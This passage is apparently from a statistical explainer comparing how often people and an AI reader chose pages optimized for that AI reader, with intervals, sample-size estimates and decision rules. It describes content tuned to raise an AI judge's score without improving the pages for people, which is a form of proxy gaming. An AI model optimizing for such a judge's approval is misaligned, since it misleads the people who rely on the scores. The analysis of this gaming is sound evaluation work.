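Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 23 to 41, far above zero. If the pairs came from the same pool and the judgements were independent, chance is very unlikely to explain why the AI reader's judgements favor the optimized versions so much more than people's do.

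People chose the optimized pages 46% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 53%. They might prefer the originals, have no preference, or even slightly prefer the optimized pages. Nearly all of the gap between people and the AI reader comes from how often the AI reader chose the optimized pages. If people's true rate were exactly 50%, the gap would still be 28 points, and the optimization would have raised the score from the AI reader without making the pages any better or worse to people.

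Giving people and the AI reader the same pairs would show which pages they disagree about, but the publisher's decision depends mainly on a larger test with people. If people's true rate is 46%, about 1,200 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting that it is below 50%.

The publisher should decide beforehand how small a loss it could accept. Say it would tolerate a true rate as low as 47%, because the optimized pages bring in more visitors. With 1,200 judgements the margin is about 2.8 points, which leads to three possible decisions:

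- If people choose the optimized version 46% of the time, the interval is 43% to 49%. People prefer the originals, so the publisher should restore them.
- If they choose it 50% of the time, the interval is 47% to 53%. Any loss is small enough to accept, and the publisher can keep the new pages if they also pass a fact check.
- If they choose it 48% of the time, the interval is 45% to 51%, and the publisher needs more judgements or a different test, such as timing visitors as they look for an answer.

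To show that a loss comes from the optimization rather than from machine prose in general, the publisher would also need a control version of each page that AI has polished but not optimized for AI readers.

Until the larger test is done, the publisher should stop treating the AI reader's 78% as a sign of better pages. It can leave the new versions online for now if they are accurate, because it can easily restore the old ones. A developer with the same numbers has more reason to pause before training a model on that reader's choices, because the model would keep its new habits after the developer stopped using the reader.
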